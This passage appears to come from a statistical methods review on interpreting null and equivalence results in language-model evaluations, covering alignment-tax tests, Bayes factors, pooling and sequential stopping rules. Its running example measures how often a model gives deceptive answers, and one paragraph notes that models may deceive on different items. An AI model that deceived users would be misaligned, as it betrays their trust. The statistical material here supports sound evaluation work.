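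An equivalence test can support a claim of no effect only for the measure it tests. One of the two models almost always answered that nothing had changed, which makes its yes-or-no answers look equivalent to guessing. But its confidence in those answers was lower when something had changed, with an AUROC of 0.647.

### A preregistered test with three verdicts

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, set the margin in advance. An alignment tax is a loss of capability caused by training a model to behave better. Yuan trained a four-billion-parameter model to prefer some answers about company filings over others, using eight random seeds, and then measured accuracy on three tasks with 160 items each: extracting details from a passage, writing a tool call in JSON, and choosing one of five labels for a query (the "router" task). The baseline was the single model from which all eight training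 runs started.

The margin was five points, or 8 of the 160 items. To pass, a task had to meet three conditions. A 90% interval based on the variation between seeds had to lie inside the margin, so did a 90% interval based on the variation between items, and at least seven of the eight seeds had to be within five points of the baseline. The results were:

| Task | Baseline accuracy | Change in points | Seed-level 90% interval | Item-level 90% interval | Seeds within 5 points | Verdict |
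|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.5% | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 | 8 of 8 | Equivalent |
| JSON | 98.75% | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 | 7 of 8 | Equivalence not shown |
| Router | 93.75% | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 | 0 of 8 | Not equivalent |

The extraction and router verdicts are clear, but the JSON verdict depends on the unit of analysis. JSON passes under the seed-level interval, which keeps the 160 items fixed and estimates how much the average would change with new training runs. It fails under the item-level interval, which keeps the eight trained models fixed and estimates how much the average would change with new items.

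The item-level interval is wider because the models tended to lose answers on the same items. The eight models lost 45 correct answers on the JSON task and gained none. These losses fell on only 17 items, and five items accounted for 28 of them. Another sample of 160 items might contain more items like those five, or none. If the researcher had treated all 1,280 answers as independent, the standard error would have been roughly half as large, the interval would have run from about −4.4 to −2.7, and the task would have passed.

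The right interval depends on the claim. Someone who cares only about those 160 items can use the seed-level interval. A claim that this kind of training preserves the ability to write tool calls is about new runs and new items, so it was sensible to require both intervals to pass. Neither interval includes variation across both runs and items, but one that did would be at least as wide as the item-level interval, so JSON would still fail.

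The result narrowly failed the equivalence test. Both intervals exclude zero, so the loss on JSON is real, and it is probably between two and five points. The result would be "different and equivalent" by the seed-level interval alone, but it is "different" by the item-level interval. A reader who could accept a six-point loss would not object to the training on this ground, while one who could accept only a one-point loss would reject it.

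The condition on individual seeds was also close. One seed lost exactly five points, and the preregistered plan didn't say whether that counted as inside the margin. Yuan counted it, but otherwise only six seeds would have been within the margin and JSON would have failed that condition too.

Yuan calls the five-point margin "researcher judgment" and says it was large enough to give the test good power if the training did no harm, and small enough for a pass to be informative. Neither reason explains why a user should accept a loss of five points. The claim that training doesn't damage capability is a non-inferiority claim, so only the lower end of each interval matters. Testing only that end wouldn't change any of the verdicts, because the JSON and router tasks both failed there.

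The preregistration also has some limits. Yuan fixed the plan after pilot runs with two of the eight seeds. Because the training was deterministic, the main experiment largely repeated the pilot runs for those two seeds, so the analysis restricted to the six new seeds is a useful check. The dates of the plan come from Yuan's own computer, and no independent service confirmed them.

### Claims of equivalence without a margin

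Stating a margin is far from normal practice in the neighbouring field of language model compression, where companies and researchers often call the loss of quality "negligible". Singh audited 17 such claims from research papers, model descriptions and companies' technical documents, of which 16 were eligible. None of the 16 stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words, and six gave a number taken from the evaluation results, such as the percentage of the original score that the compressed model kept. Item-by-item results for the tasks behind the claims were not released in any of the 16 cases, so outsiders could not run a paired test. Singh does not say that any of the claims is false, and many may well be true.

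An experiment in the same paper compared two versions of one model, compressed with GPTQ and AWQ, on 1,000 maths questions, and repeated the comparison with five different samples of the text that guides the compression. On average, the GPTQ version was 0.58 points more accurate, but on 17.66% of the questions one version was right and the other wrong. Only the GPTQ version was right on 9.12%, and only the AWQ version on 8.54%. With this much disagreement, comparing a single pair of models on 1,000 questions gives a 90% interval that extends 2.2 points either side of the measured gap, so it can never show equivalence within two points. The gap also varied with the sample of text, from 2.2 points in GPTQ's favour to 2.3 points in AWQ's.

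A successful equivalence test would show that the two versions' average scores are close, but not that the versions behave alike, since they differ on more than one question in six. In a safety evaluation, two models with the same rate of deception may deceive on different items, so a developer who has studied where one model fails can't assume that the other fails in the same places.

Singh calculates that showing equivalence within two points at this discordance rate takes 2,730 questions for 80% power, if the true difference is zero. This appears to be too low. The formula adds 1.645 and 0.84, which allows the estimate a 20% chance of failing on one side. But a two-sided equivalence test can fail on both sides, so with 2,730 questions the chance of failure is 40% and the power is 60%. The paper's appendix explains why the first number should be 1.645 but does not discuss the second. Using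 1.28 in place of 0.84 gives

(1.645 + 1.28)² × 0.1766 / 0.02² ≈ 3,780 questions

The same correction raises every sample size in the paper's tables by about 39%. For a typical compressed model, the number of MMLU questions required rises from 2,164 to about 3,000. The original figures are correct for a non-inferiority test, which may be what most users of compressed models want, since they have no reason to object if compression improves the score.

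The correction also reverses the paper's remark that detecting a difference as large as the margin takes more questions than showing equivalence within it. At this discordance rate, detecting a two-point difference takes about 3,460 questions, fewer than the 3,780 needed to show equivalence.

The correction has little effect on the audit. Singh could assess the size of the evaluation for 11 of the 16 claims, using a two-point margin and discordance rates estimated from other compressed models. Ten evaluations were large enough both before and after the correction. The eleventh, from the original GPTQ paper, had 1,838 items. The uncorrected formula required between 1,364 and 4,328 items, depending on the discordance rate, so that evaluation might have been large enough. The corrected range starts at about 1,890, which makes it slightly too small even at the lowest estimated discordance rate.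 Most of these claims therefore had a large enough evaluation for an equivalence test, but nobody had set a margin or published the data needed to run one.

### When neither test can succeed

Some experiments are too small to show either a difference or equivalence, even when they produce thousands of answers. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tests whether language models withhold medical information by presenting 22 clinical cases both as a question from a patient and as a consultation from a doctor. All five models in the main comparison left out more of the necessary information when the patient asked. One preregistered hypothesis was that this gap would be larger in models with more safety training. The correlation between the models' rankings by safety training and by size of the gap was 0.10. Gringras reports no support for the hypothesis and says the test was underpowered.

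The unit of analysis for this question is the model, so there are only five observations. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, and a two-sided test would be significant only if the rankings matched perfectly or were exactly reversed. The next strongest correlation, 0.9, gives p = 0.08.

An equivalence test would also have been inconclusive, because a rough 90% interval for the correlation runs from −0.8 to +0.9, which includes a strong relationship in either direction. The result is therefore no evidence that safety training is unrelated to withholding information from patients. Testing more clinical cases would make the estimate of each model's gap more precise but would not add any models. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 with 80% power would take about 30 models, and showing that the correlation lies within 0.3 of zero would take about 90.

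## How far a null result should change belief

A researcher can use an equivalence test to reject effects of a stated size, but it doesn't give the probability that a training method works, which also depends on how plausible the method was before the experiment. The likelihood ratio measures how much the result should change that probability. It is the probability of the result if the method works, divided by the probability of the same result if it doesn't.

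### The likelihood ratio of a bare null result

Suppose a reader learns only that a result was not significant. If the method has the stated effect, the probability of this is 1 − power. If the method does nothing, it is 1 − threshold. Therefore

likelihood ratio = (1 − power) / (1 − threshold)

To update a belief after a null result, the reader multiplies the odds that the effect exists by a ratio: the probability of a null result if the effect exists, divided by the probability of a null result if it doesn't. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1, and 80% means odds of 4. With 80% power and a threshold of 0.05, the ratio is 0.20/0.95 = 0.21. A reader who started at 50% would then have odds of 0.21, which is a probability of 0.21/1.21, or 17%.

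The table applies this to the running example, a fall in deception from 20% to 15%:

| Power | Items per arm | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the effect, starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 144 | 0.84 | 46% | 77% |
| 50% | 442 | 0.53 | 34% | 68% |
| 80% | 903 | 0.21 | 17% | 46% |
| 95% | 1,495 | 0.05 | 5% | 17% |

A null result from a small experiment should barely change anyone's mind about whether a method works. A null result from an experiment with 80% power is stronger evidence, but someone who had good reasons to expect the method to work could still think the chance that it works is close to even.

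A significant result usually changes belief more than a null result does. Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, gives the likelihood ratio of a significant result as power divided by the significance threshold, which is 16 at 80% power and a threshold of 0.05. Lakens and Etz (2017), in *Too True to be Bad*, point out that a null result from the same experiment divides the odds of a real effect by only 4.75. The two results are equally strong only at 95% power, where each changes the odds by a factor of 19.

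These calculations assume that the experiment was carried out correctly. If there is a 20% chance that a bug stopped the training from having any effect, and power is 80% without the bug, a method that works gives a null result with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.35. The likelihood ratio rises from 0.21 to 0.37, and belief that the method works falls from 50% to 27% instead of 17%.

These figures also depend on the assumption that the method either cuts deception by exactly five points or does nothing. The same null result is weaker evidence against smaller effects. With 903 items per arm, the power to detect a 2.5-point fall is about 27%, so a null result lowers belief in that effect, as opposed to no effect, only from 50% to 43%. For a one-point fall, belief drops only to 49%.

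A method can be worth keeping even if we think it has less than a 50% chance of working. Pauker notes that doctors may reasonably give a low-risk treatment for a serious disease even when it probably won't help. A developer might likewise keep a cheap safeguard that has a 30% chance of working.

### What the estimate adds

Reporting only that a result was "not significant" omits most of what the experiment found. Two earlier examples with 900 items per arm were both non-significant, so according to the table, belief in a five-point effect would fall to about 17% in each case, even though one found a reduction of 1.0 points and the other a reduction of 3.4 points.

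If the estimate follows a bell curve around the true effect, the likelihood ratio for a true effect d against no effect is

exp[(estimate × d − d²/2) / standard error²]

For the 1.0-point reduction, with a standard error of 1.87, the likelihood ratio of a five-point effect to no effect is exp[(5 − 12.5)/3.49] = 0.12, which is stronger evidence against the five-point effect than non-significance alone. For the 3.4-point reduction the ratio is 4.2, so belief in the five-point effect rises from 50% to 81% even though the result is not significant.

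A low-powered experiment can also give strong evidence against an effect. With 400 items per arm, power is 46%, and knowing only that the result was non-significant gives a likelihood ratio of 0.57, which is weak evidence. But if deceptive answers rose from 80 to 92, the ratio would be about 0.04, or 26 to 1 against a five-point reduction. *Four reasons to prefer Bayesian analyses over significance testing* (Dienes and Mclatchie, 2017) uses case studies to show that a low-powered null result may provide a lot of evidence for "no effect", while a high-powered one may provide almost none.

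### Bayes factors

Few researchers expect an effect of exactly five points. A Bayes factor replaces the single value with a distribution of effects that seemed plausible before the experiment. It is the probability of the data averaged over that distribution, divided by the probability of the data if there is no effect. Values above 1 favour an effect and values below 1 favour no effect.

In the experiment that found a 1.0-point reduction, deception started at 20%, so it could not have fallen by more than 20 points. A researcher with no other information might treat every fall from 0 to 20 points as equally plausible. The height at 1.0 of a bell curve centred on a possible effect, with a standard deviation of 1.87, measures how well that effect predicts the observed estimate. The average height over all effects from 0 to 20 is 0.035, and the height for an effect of zero is 0.185. The Bayes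 factor is therefore 0.035/0.185 = 0.19, or about 5 to 1 in favour of no effect.

Other assumptions give different answers. Dienes (2014), in *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results*, suggests two ways to represent a rough expectation. One is a normal distribution around the expected effect, with a standard deviation half that size. The other is a half-normal distribution, which treats small effects as the most plausible and rules out harm. The table applies them to three non-significant results, along with the uniform distribution and a single value:

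| Effects thought plausible beforehand | 20 and 15 deceptive answers of 100 | 180 and 171 of 900 | 180 and 149 of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 5 points | 1.5 | 0.12 | 4.2 |
| Normal, mean 5, standard deviation 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.30 | 3.1 |
| Half-normal, standard deviation 5 | 1.3 | 0.55 | 3.2 |
| Uniform from 0 to 20 | 0.85 | 0.19 | 1.3 |

By a common convention, a Bayes factor above 3 or below 1/3 is substantial evidence and anything between is inconclusive. The experiment with 100 items is inconclusive on every row. The middle experiment gives substantial evidence for no effect on three rows but not with the half-normal distribution, because that distribution puts much of its weight on effects of a point or two, which the data can't distinguish from zero. The uniform distribution lowers the Bayes factor because it puts three-quarters of its weight on reductions of more than five points,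 which fit the data poorly.

A low Bayes factor doesn't rule out every worthwhile effect. In an example from Dienes, footballers who imagine practising score 0.4 more goals out of 100 kicks, with a standard error of 1. Real practice adds 12 goals, so the theory that imagining helps is taken to predict any gain from 0 to 12 with equal probability. The Bayes factor is 0.15, which counts as substantial evidence for no effect over this theory, because the theory gave most of its weight to gains much larger than 0.4. But the data barely distinguish a gain of one goal from no gain, with a likelihood ratio of 0.90.

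Reanalyses suggest that most published null results are weak evidence for no effect. *Using Bayes factors for testing hypotheses about intervention effectiveness in addictions research* examined 55 non-significant findings from 12 studies. Eleven had Bayes factors below 1/3, which favours no effect, and two had Bayes factors above 3, which favours an effect. The other 42 were inconclusive, though 26 of those leaned towards an effect. *A Bayesian Analysis of Evidence in Support of the Null Hypothesis* (Brydges and Bielak, 2019) examined 195 non-significant t-tests from psychology of ageing research and found strong evidence for the null hypothesis in fewer than 8%.

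### The region of practical equivalence

A researcher may care more about whether an effect is negligible than whether it is exactly zero. The psychologist John Kruschke proposed a Bayesian rule for judging this. The researcher sets a region of practical equivalence (ROPE) around zero, which serves the same purpose as an equivalence margin, and chooses a prior distribution. Combining the prior with the data gives a posterior distribution, which shows how plausible each effect size is. The 95% highest density interval (HDI) contains 95% of the posterior, and every value inside it has a higher density than any value outside.

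If the whole highest density interval (HDI) lies inside the region of practical equivalence (ROPE), the researcher accepts "no effect" for practical purposes. If the HDI lies entirely outside the ROPE, the researcher rejects "no effect". If the two partly overlap, the researcher withholds judgment.

With a flat prior and a large sample, the HDI is almost the same as the 95% confidence interval. The usual equivalence test uses a 90% interval, so the ROPE rule is harder to pass. Suppose 900 items per arm produce 180 and 166 deceptive answers. The 90% interval for the reduction runs from −1.5 to +4.6 points, which passes an equivalence test with a five-point margin. The 95% interval extends past that margin to +5.2, so the ROPE rule gives no decision.

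Unlike an equivalence test, the posterior distribution also gives the probability that the effect lies within a given range. For the experiment with 180 and 171 deceptive answers, a flat prior gives a 98% probability that the method changes the deception rate by less than five percentage points in either direction.

The same distribution can provide a Bayes factor for the whole region. *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE) Procedure* (2019) uses a link between the two methods to calculate Bayes factors from ordinary Bayesian software. For example, a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of five points gives a 68% probability that the effect is within five points of zero, or odds of 2.2. After the same experiment, the probability is 99% and the odds are about 103, so the Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the new odds to the old, is nearly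 50. The Bayes factors in the table were much closer to 1 because they compared an effect with exactly zero. This experiment is very good evidence that the effect is smaller than five points, but much weaker evidence that there is none.

Etz, Chávez de la Peña and colleagues (2024), in *The HDI+ROPE decision rule is logically incoherent but we can fix it*, object that the rule's verdict can depend on the scale. In their example, a hamster correctly identifies whether cheese is safe in 32 of 47 trials, and the ROPE for guessing is 47% to 53%. On the probability scale, the HDI runs from 54% to 80%, so the rule rejects guessing. On the odds scale, it runs from 1.02 to 3.61 and overlaps the equivalent ROPE of 0.89 to 1.13, so the rule gives no decision. The verdicts differ despite identical data and priors because stretching the scale changes the probability density, and therefore which values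 fall inside the HDI. Etz and colleagues recommend an interval that cuts 2.5% of the probability from each end, because it gives the same verdict on every scale.

### Objections to Bayesian methods

The most common complaint is that the prior affects the answer. For one experiment in the table above, the Bayes factor ranged from 0.12 to 0.55 depending on the prior. Someone who wants to support "no effect" could choose a prior that gives a lot of weight to implausibly large effects. Dienes replies that the prior is public, so others can challenge it, and recommends checking whether other reasonable priors lead to the same conclusion. The prior must not be based on the effect being tested, because that would use the same data twice.

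A standard prior would remove some of this freedom. In 2009 Jeffrey Rouder and colleagues proposed a default prior for t-tests, a bell-like distribution with heavy tails, centred on zero. Dienes objects that science has no default theory, and that a default prior is relevant only if it matches what the theory being tested predicts. For a safety intervention, results from similar methods are probably a better guide to the prior than a general default. Fixing the prior before seeing the data, like fixing an equivalence margin in advance, prevents researchers from choosing it to suit the result.

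The cut-offs of 3 and 1/3 are also arbitrary. Lakens and Etz mention 8 and 32 as benchmarks for moderately strong and strong evidence. A reader can update a belief without a cut-off, and a researcher deciding whether to claim an effect can choose one based on how harmful each kind of error would be. *re:Linde et al. (2021)* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2021) gives the rule that minimises the average loss. If the prior probability of an effect is q, and wrongly claiming an effect is k times as harmful as missing one, the researcher should claim an effect when the Bayes factor exceeds k(1 − q)/q. If a method has a 20% prior chance of working and a false claim is three times as harmful as a miss, the cut-off is 3 × 0.8/0.2 = 12.

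More seriously, the usual cut-offs don't limit error rates. In simulations by Linde and colleagues with a narrow margin of 0.1, researchers who used a Bayes factor cut-off of 3 or 10 could wrongly claim equivalence more than 60% of the time when the true effect was as large as the margin. The ROPE rule with a 95% HDI was so strict that its error rate fell well below 5%, which makes real equivalence harder to show.

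Campbell and Gustafson repeated the simulations after adjusting every method to have the same maximum error rate. Bayes factors, the ROPE rule and an optimal equivalence test then had almost identical power, and the prior made hardly any difference. The Bayes factor threshold that gave a 5% error rate varied from 4 to 196, depending on the sample size, margin and prior. They conclude that apparent advantages in power come from different error rates, and that researchers should choose a method by what they want it to achieve. An equivalence test limits how often researchers wrongly claim equivalence, even in the worst case, while a Bayes factor minimises average losses if effects follow the prior. A guaranteed error rate is useful to a developer who will make many release decisions with the same procedure. A reader who wants to know what one experiment implies needs a likelihood ratio or a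 Bayes factor.

### Combining several null results

Suppose three teams independently test the training method with 335 items per arm, which gives each team 40% power to detect a five-point reduction. All three will miss the effect about 22% of the time (0.6³). At least two will miss it 65% of the time, so a reader who sides with the majority will usually conclude that a working method has failed.

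More studies make this problem worse. The chance that most are significant falls from 35% with three such studies to 21% with 15. Reviewers call this method of summarising research vote-counting. *On the benefits of systematic reviews for wildlife parasitology* advises against ever using it, because it ignores the size and precision of each estimate.

Likelihood ratios are a better way to combine significant and non-significant results, because they take power into account. Each null result at 40% power has a ratio of 0.6/0.95 = 0.63, and three of them multiply to 0.25, or 4 to 1 against the effect. If one of the three had been significant, the combined ratio would have been 3.2 in favour, even though the other two were not. In an example from Lakens and Etz, three significant and three non-significant results at 80% power favour an effect by 38 to 1.

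The three estimates contain much more information than the verdicts. Suppose the untreated model gives 67 deceptive answers in every study, and the treated model gives 50, 52 and 55:

| Study | Reduction | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.1 points | 2.9 | 0.08 |
| Second | 4.5 points | 2.9 | 0.13 |
| Third | 3.6 points | 3.0 | 0.23 |
| Pooled | 4.4 points | 1.7 | 0.01 |

To pool them, the researcher weights each estimate by 1 divided by its squared standard error and takes the average. The pooled standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the summed weights. None of the three results is significant, but the pooled result is, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 7.7 points. The pooled result favours a five-point effect over no effect by about 26 to 1, whereas the three non-significant verdicts alone gave 4 to 1 against it.

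The same pattern can occur in real research. Lakens and Etz describe a set of 18 psychology experiments, only two of which had significant results. Judged only by whether each result was significant, the experiments favoured an effect by at most 1.7 to 1, but a meta-analysis of the full data supported an effect.

Multiplying Bayes factors from separate studies can also miss an effect. With the uniform prior from 0 to 20 points, the three studies have Bayes factors of 1.6, 1.1 and 0.7, which multiply to 1.2, while the pooled estimate has a Bayes factor of 5.8. The product is too low because each calculation starts from the original prior instead of using what the previous study showed about the size of the effect. *Bayesian evidence synthesis as a flexible alternative to meta-analysis* found the same problem in simulations. When the true effect was small and varied little between studies,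 each underpowered study favoured the null hypothesis, so combining their Bayes factors rarely detected the effect.

The simple pooling formula assumes that all the studies estimate one common effect. *Power analysis for random‐effects meta‐analysis* states that, under this assumption, the pooled test always has more power than any single study in it. Here its power is 84%. But if each team trained one model per arm, and deception rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of four points, the three pairs of models have different true effects. Allowing for this raises the pooled standard error from 1.7 to 3.7 points and the p-value from 0.01 to 0.23. Three studies are too few to estimate that variation reliably, so the researcher would need an estimate from elsewhere.

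Pooling also assumes that the studies are independent and that none is missing. If several teams use the same untreated model for comparison, its chance deviations affect all their results, and adding more such studies won't average those out. If teams publish only their significant results, the pooled estimate will exaggerate the effect. If they report null results only as "not significant", nobody can pool them, so each report should include the estimate and its standard error.

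## Many outcomes, repeated looks and rules for stopping

A significance threshold of 0.05 limits false positives to 5% for one outcome tested once. Researchers often test several outcomes, or test one outcome several times as the data come in, and both practices raise the false positive rate. The usual remedies reduce power, which makes null results harder to interpret.

### Ten outcomes instead of one

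Suppose the researcher in the running example measures deception, flattery, refusals and seven other behaviours, and tests each at a threshold of 0.05. If the training method changes nothing and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.005, which keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%.

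After the correction, a result has to lie 2.81 standard errors from zero to be significant, instead of 1.96. In the power formula, (2.81 + 0.84)² = 13.3 replaces 7.85, so the sample needed for 80% power grows by 70%, from 903 items per arm to about 1,530. With 903 items per arm, power falls to 50% and the likelihood ratio of a null result rises from 0.21 to 0.50. A null result after the correction is therefore much weaker evidence against the method.

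Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when outcomes tend to move together, as *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes about its own 21 tests of one method on related models. Two other procedures are less strict. Both sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare each with its own threshold. Here are the five smallest of ten p-values, where the other five are all above 0.1:

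| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 0.0054 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |

Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by ten, the next with 0.05 divided by nine, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It yields two significant results here, one more than Bonferroni, with the same guarantee. The Benjamini–Hochberg method yields four. It controls the false discovery rate, which is the average share of significant results that are false. This suits a team screening many methods for a follow-up experiment, but gives a weaker guarantee for any single claim.

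A researcher can avoid the correction by naming one primary outcome in advance. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends choosing one metric tied to the main claim, adding a few secondary metrics, and reporting the secondary ones whether or not they make the method look good. If the deception rate were the primary outcome, it would still be tested at a threshold of 0.05 with 903 items.

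A claim that requires every test to succeed needs no correction for multiple testing. Yuan did not correct for the three capability tasks because the main hypothesis required all three to pass the equivalence test. Extra tests make such a claim harder to reach by luck but also reduce power. If three independent tests each have 80% power, all three succeed only 51% of the time.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can also be wrong when a researcher is looking for side effects. If a safeguard might damage any of ten capabilities, a corrected threshold of 0.005 makes real damage harder to detect, so the safeguard looks safer than it is. Requiring a non-inferiority test on each capability is better.

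### Twenty versions of one training method

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, reports a large null result of this kind. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers, with one marked as better. Li compared the original DPO with 19 variants on a small model, using five seeds for each, and measured accuracy on school maths problems. With 19 tests, the Bonferroni threshold was 0.0026.

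No variant was significantly better than the original. The best, ORPO, was 4.1 points more accurate, but its p-value of 0.013 did not count as significant. The only variant that differed significantly, SimPO, was 11.5 points worse. Li concludes that changes of this kind bring "negligible gains".

The experiment could not have shown that. With five runs per arm and a standard deviation of two points between runs, which is typical of Li's results, the corrected test has 80% power only if the true gain is about seven points. It would detect a three-point gain about 11% of the time. The paper says five seeds give 80% power to detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, but the power is about 20% without the correction and 2% with it. Reaching 80% would take about 26 runs per arm without the correction and 49 with it. The uncorrected 95% interval for ORPO's gain is 1.3 to 6.9 points, and allowing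 for 19 tests widens it to about −2 to +10. Neither interval shows that the gain is negligible.

A software fault also made the final training loss identical across all five seeds for 12 of the 20 methods, because the program did not use the seed when ordering the training data. It is unclear how much of the real variation between runs the five seeds captured. Li fixed the fault and retrained five methods with three seeds each. One variant, IPO, then scored between 52.0% and 52.5%, while the original scored between 48.2% and 49.6%. Three runs of each are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that a gain of about three points may be real.

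### Stopping when the result looks right

A p-value drifts up and down as data accumulate. Checking it repeatedly and stopping at the first value below 0.05 is called optional stopping. With three evenly spaced checks, the false positive rate is 10.7%, according to *data peeking without p hacking* (2014). The James Lind Library describes a 1974 calculation in which ten checks gave a rate of nearly 20%. *Error control*, a chapter of Lakens's statistics textbook, points out that a researcher with unlimited resources can always get a significant result this way.

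Adding training runs has the same effect. Suppose a researcher trains three models per arm, tests the difference, and adds three more per arm whenever p is above 0.05, up to 15 per arm. A method that does nothing then has about a 14% chance of a significant result. The chance is above 5% because the researcher decides whether to continue based on the result. The extra runs in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* did not raise this chance, because no result from the first three could have been significant.

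Stopping because early runs look flat causes the opposite error. Suppose the researcher trains one model per arm, tests each on 500 prompts, and gives up if deception has not fallen. With a standard deviation of four points between runs, the standard error of the difference between arms is 6.1 points. The researcher would then have a 21% chance of abandoning a method that truly cuts deception by five points.

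### Planning the looks in advance

A group-sequential design allows repeated looks without raising the false positive rate. Before starting, the researcher sets the maximum sample size, the number of looks and a stricter threshold for each look, so that the total false positive rate is 5%. Each look uses all the data collected so far. If the p-value is below that look's threshold, the experiment stops with a significant result, and otherwise it continues.

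*Sequential methods and trial protocols* lists thresholds for five looks under several schemes, including these two. The last column shows the maximum sample for 80% power in the running example:

| Scheme | Look 1 | Look 2 | Look 3 | Look 4 | Look 5 | Maximum items per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 1,110 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 0.000005 | 0.0013 | 0.0085 | 0.0228 | 0.0417 | 928 |

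Pocock's scheme makes early stopping easier, while O'Brien and Fleming's barely increases the maximum.

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies Pocock's thresholds to model evaluation and lists several reasons to stop, including that the difference falls within an equivalence margin. Stopping for that reason supports a claim of equivalence only if the whole adjusted interval is inside the margin.

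Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023), in *AdaStop*, apply the idea to training runs in reinforcement learning. Their test adds runs in batches, for example five at a time, until it finds a difference or reaches a maximum. In one comparison, two methods reached the maximum of 30 runs each without a significant difference. Mathieu and colleagues report that the methods "perform equally", although they also acknowledge that the test is inconclusive in that situation.

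These thresholds only let an experiment stop early for success. If a method does nothing, the experiment runs to its maximum at least 95% of the time. To save effort on methods that don't work, the experiment also needs a futility rule.

### Conditional power and futility rules

Conditional power is the probability that the final result will be significant, given the data so far and an assumed effect for the rest. Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues (2025), in *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, give the formula. If t is the fraction of the data collected, z is the current estimate divided by its standard error, and θ is the value of z expected at the end, then

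conditional power = Φ([z√t + θ(1 − t) − 1.96] / √(1 − t))

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. For a design with 80% power, θ is 2.80.

Suppose the researcher planned 903 items per arm and finds a one-point reduction halfway through. The standard error at that point is 2.5 points, so z is 0.40, which contributes 0.40 × √0.5 = 0.28 to the final z. If the method really cuts deception by five points, the second half should add 1.40, for an expected total of 1.68. This is 0.28 short of the 1.96 needed for significance, or 0.4 standard deviations of the noise in the second half, so the probability of a significant final result is 35%.

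If the researcher instead assumes that the second half will repeat the one-point reduction, conditional power is only 2%. Many trials use this "current trend" assumption, but it relies on a noisy early estimate. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues consider a design with 80% power that stops whenever conditional power falls below 20%. With six looks based on the current trend, the chance of missing a real effect rises from 20% to 42%. If the calculation always assumes the planned effect, that chance can't exceed 0.20/(1 − 0.20), or 25%, however often the researcher looks.

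The lung cancer trial LUME-Lung 2 illustrates the danger. Its monitoring board recommended stopping enrolment for futility in 2011, when conditional power was about 10% under the current trend but 62% under the planned effect. The final analysis a year later found a significant benefit (p = 0.0435).

A futility rule can't increase false positives, since it only removes chances to reach significance, but it reduces power somewhat. *Design and Analysis of group-sequential clinical trials* (2021) explains that regulators generally prefer futility rules that researchers may override. The researcher therefore calculates the significance thresholds as if no futility rule existed.

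Ortega‐Villa and colleagues also recommend repeating the original power calculation with updated estimates of the noise or the base rate, to check whether a null result would still be meaningful. In one COVID-19 trial, only five of the first 558 patients had any of the outcomes it counted, too few to answer the trial's question.

### Tests that stay valid at any time

Always-valid tests let the researcher check the results after every item and stop for any reason. They can be understood as a series of bets. In the earlier paired comparison of 400 items, 40 improved and 20 worsened. If the method does nothing, half of the changed items should be improvements, and if it works as hoped, two-thirds should be. The researcher starts with an imaginary £1, multiplies it by 4/3 after every improvement and by 2/3 after every worsening, and ends with about £30.

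If the method does nothing, these bets are fair and the expected amount stays at £1. The chance that the amount ever reaches £20 is then at most 1 in 20, so reaching £20 is significant at the 0.05 level whenever it happens. Statisticians call the amount an e-value, and *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) gives 1 divided by the e-value as the p-value. Here the p-value is 0.033, compared with 0.007 for an ordinary one-sided test. A researcher who split the stake to bet on harm as well would have only £15, which is not significant, although the two-sided exact test on the same data gave p = 0.013.

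For 80% power with the one-sided bet, the researcher needs to be prepared to test up to about 540 items, compared with 365 for an ordinary one-sided test. Most experiments stop early if the method works, so the average is about 320 items. If the method has no effect, nearly all experiments run to 540.

The matching interval is a confidence sequence, which the researcher can recalculate after every item with a 95% probability that all the intervals contain the true difference. One common version extends at least 3.0 standard errors to either side instead of 1.96, so an interval of a given width takes about 2.4 times as many items, but the researcher can stop as soon as the interval excludes zero or fits inside an equivalence margin. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) uses always-valid methods to decide whether an update made a model better,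 made it worse or left it unchanged within a tolerance. Stopping early saves the fewest items when models are similar, and *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) warns that comparing such models may take almost the full benchmark.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much larger a sample must be to allow repeated looks at the data. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, find that existing methods often need nearly twice the sample to match an ordinary test. Their alternative, which predicts whether the planned final test would reject the null hypothesis, needs a maximum sample only about 2% larger. Baas and ter Schure (2026), in *Adaptive clinical trials based on design-optimal e-values with automatic curtailment*, show that e-values tuned to a fixed maximum sample can compete with standard designs in single-arm trials.

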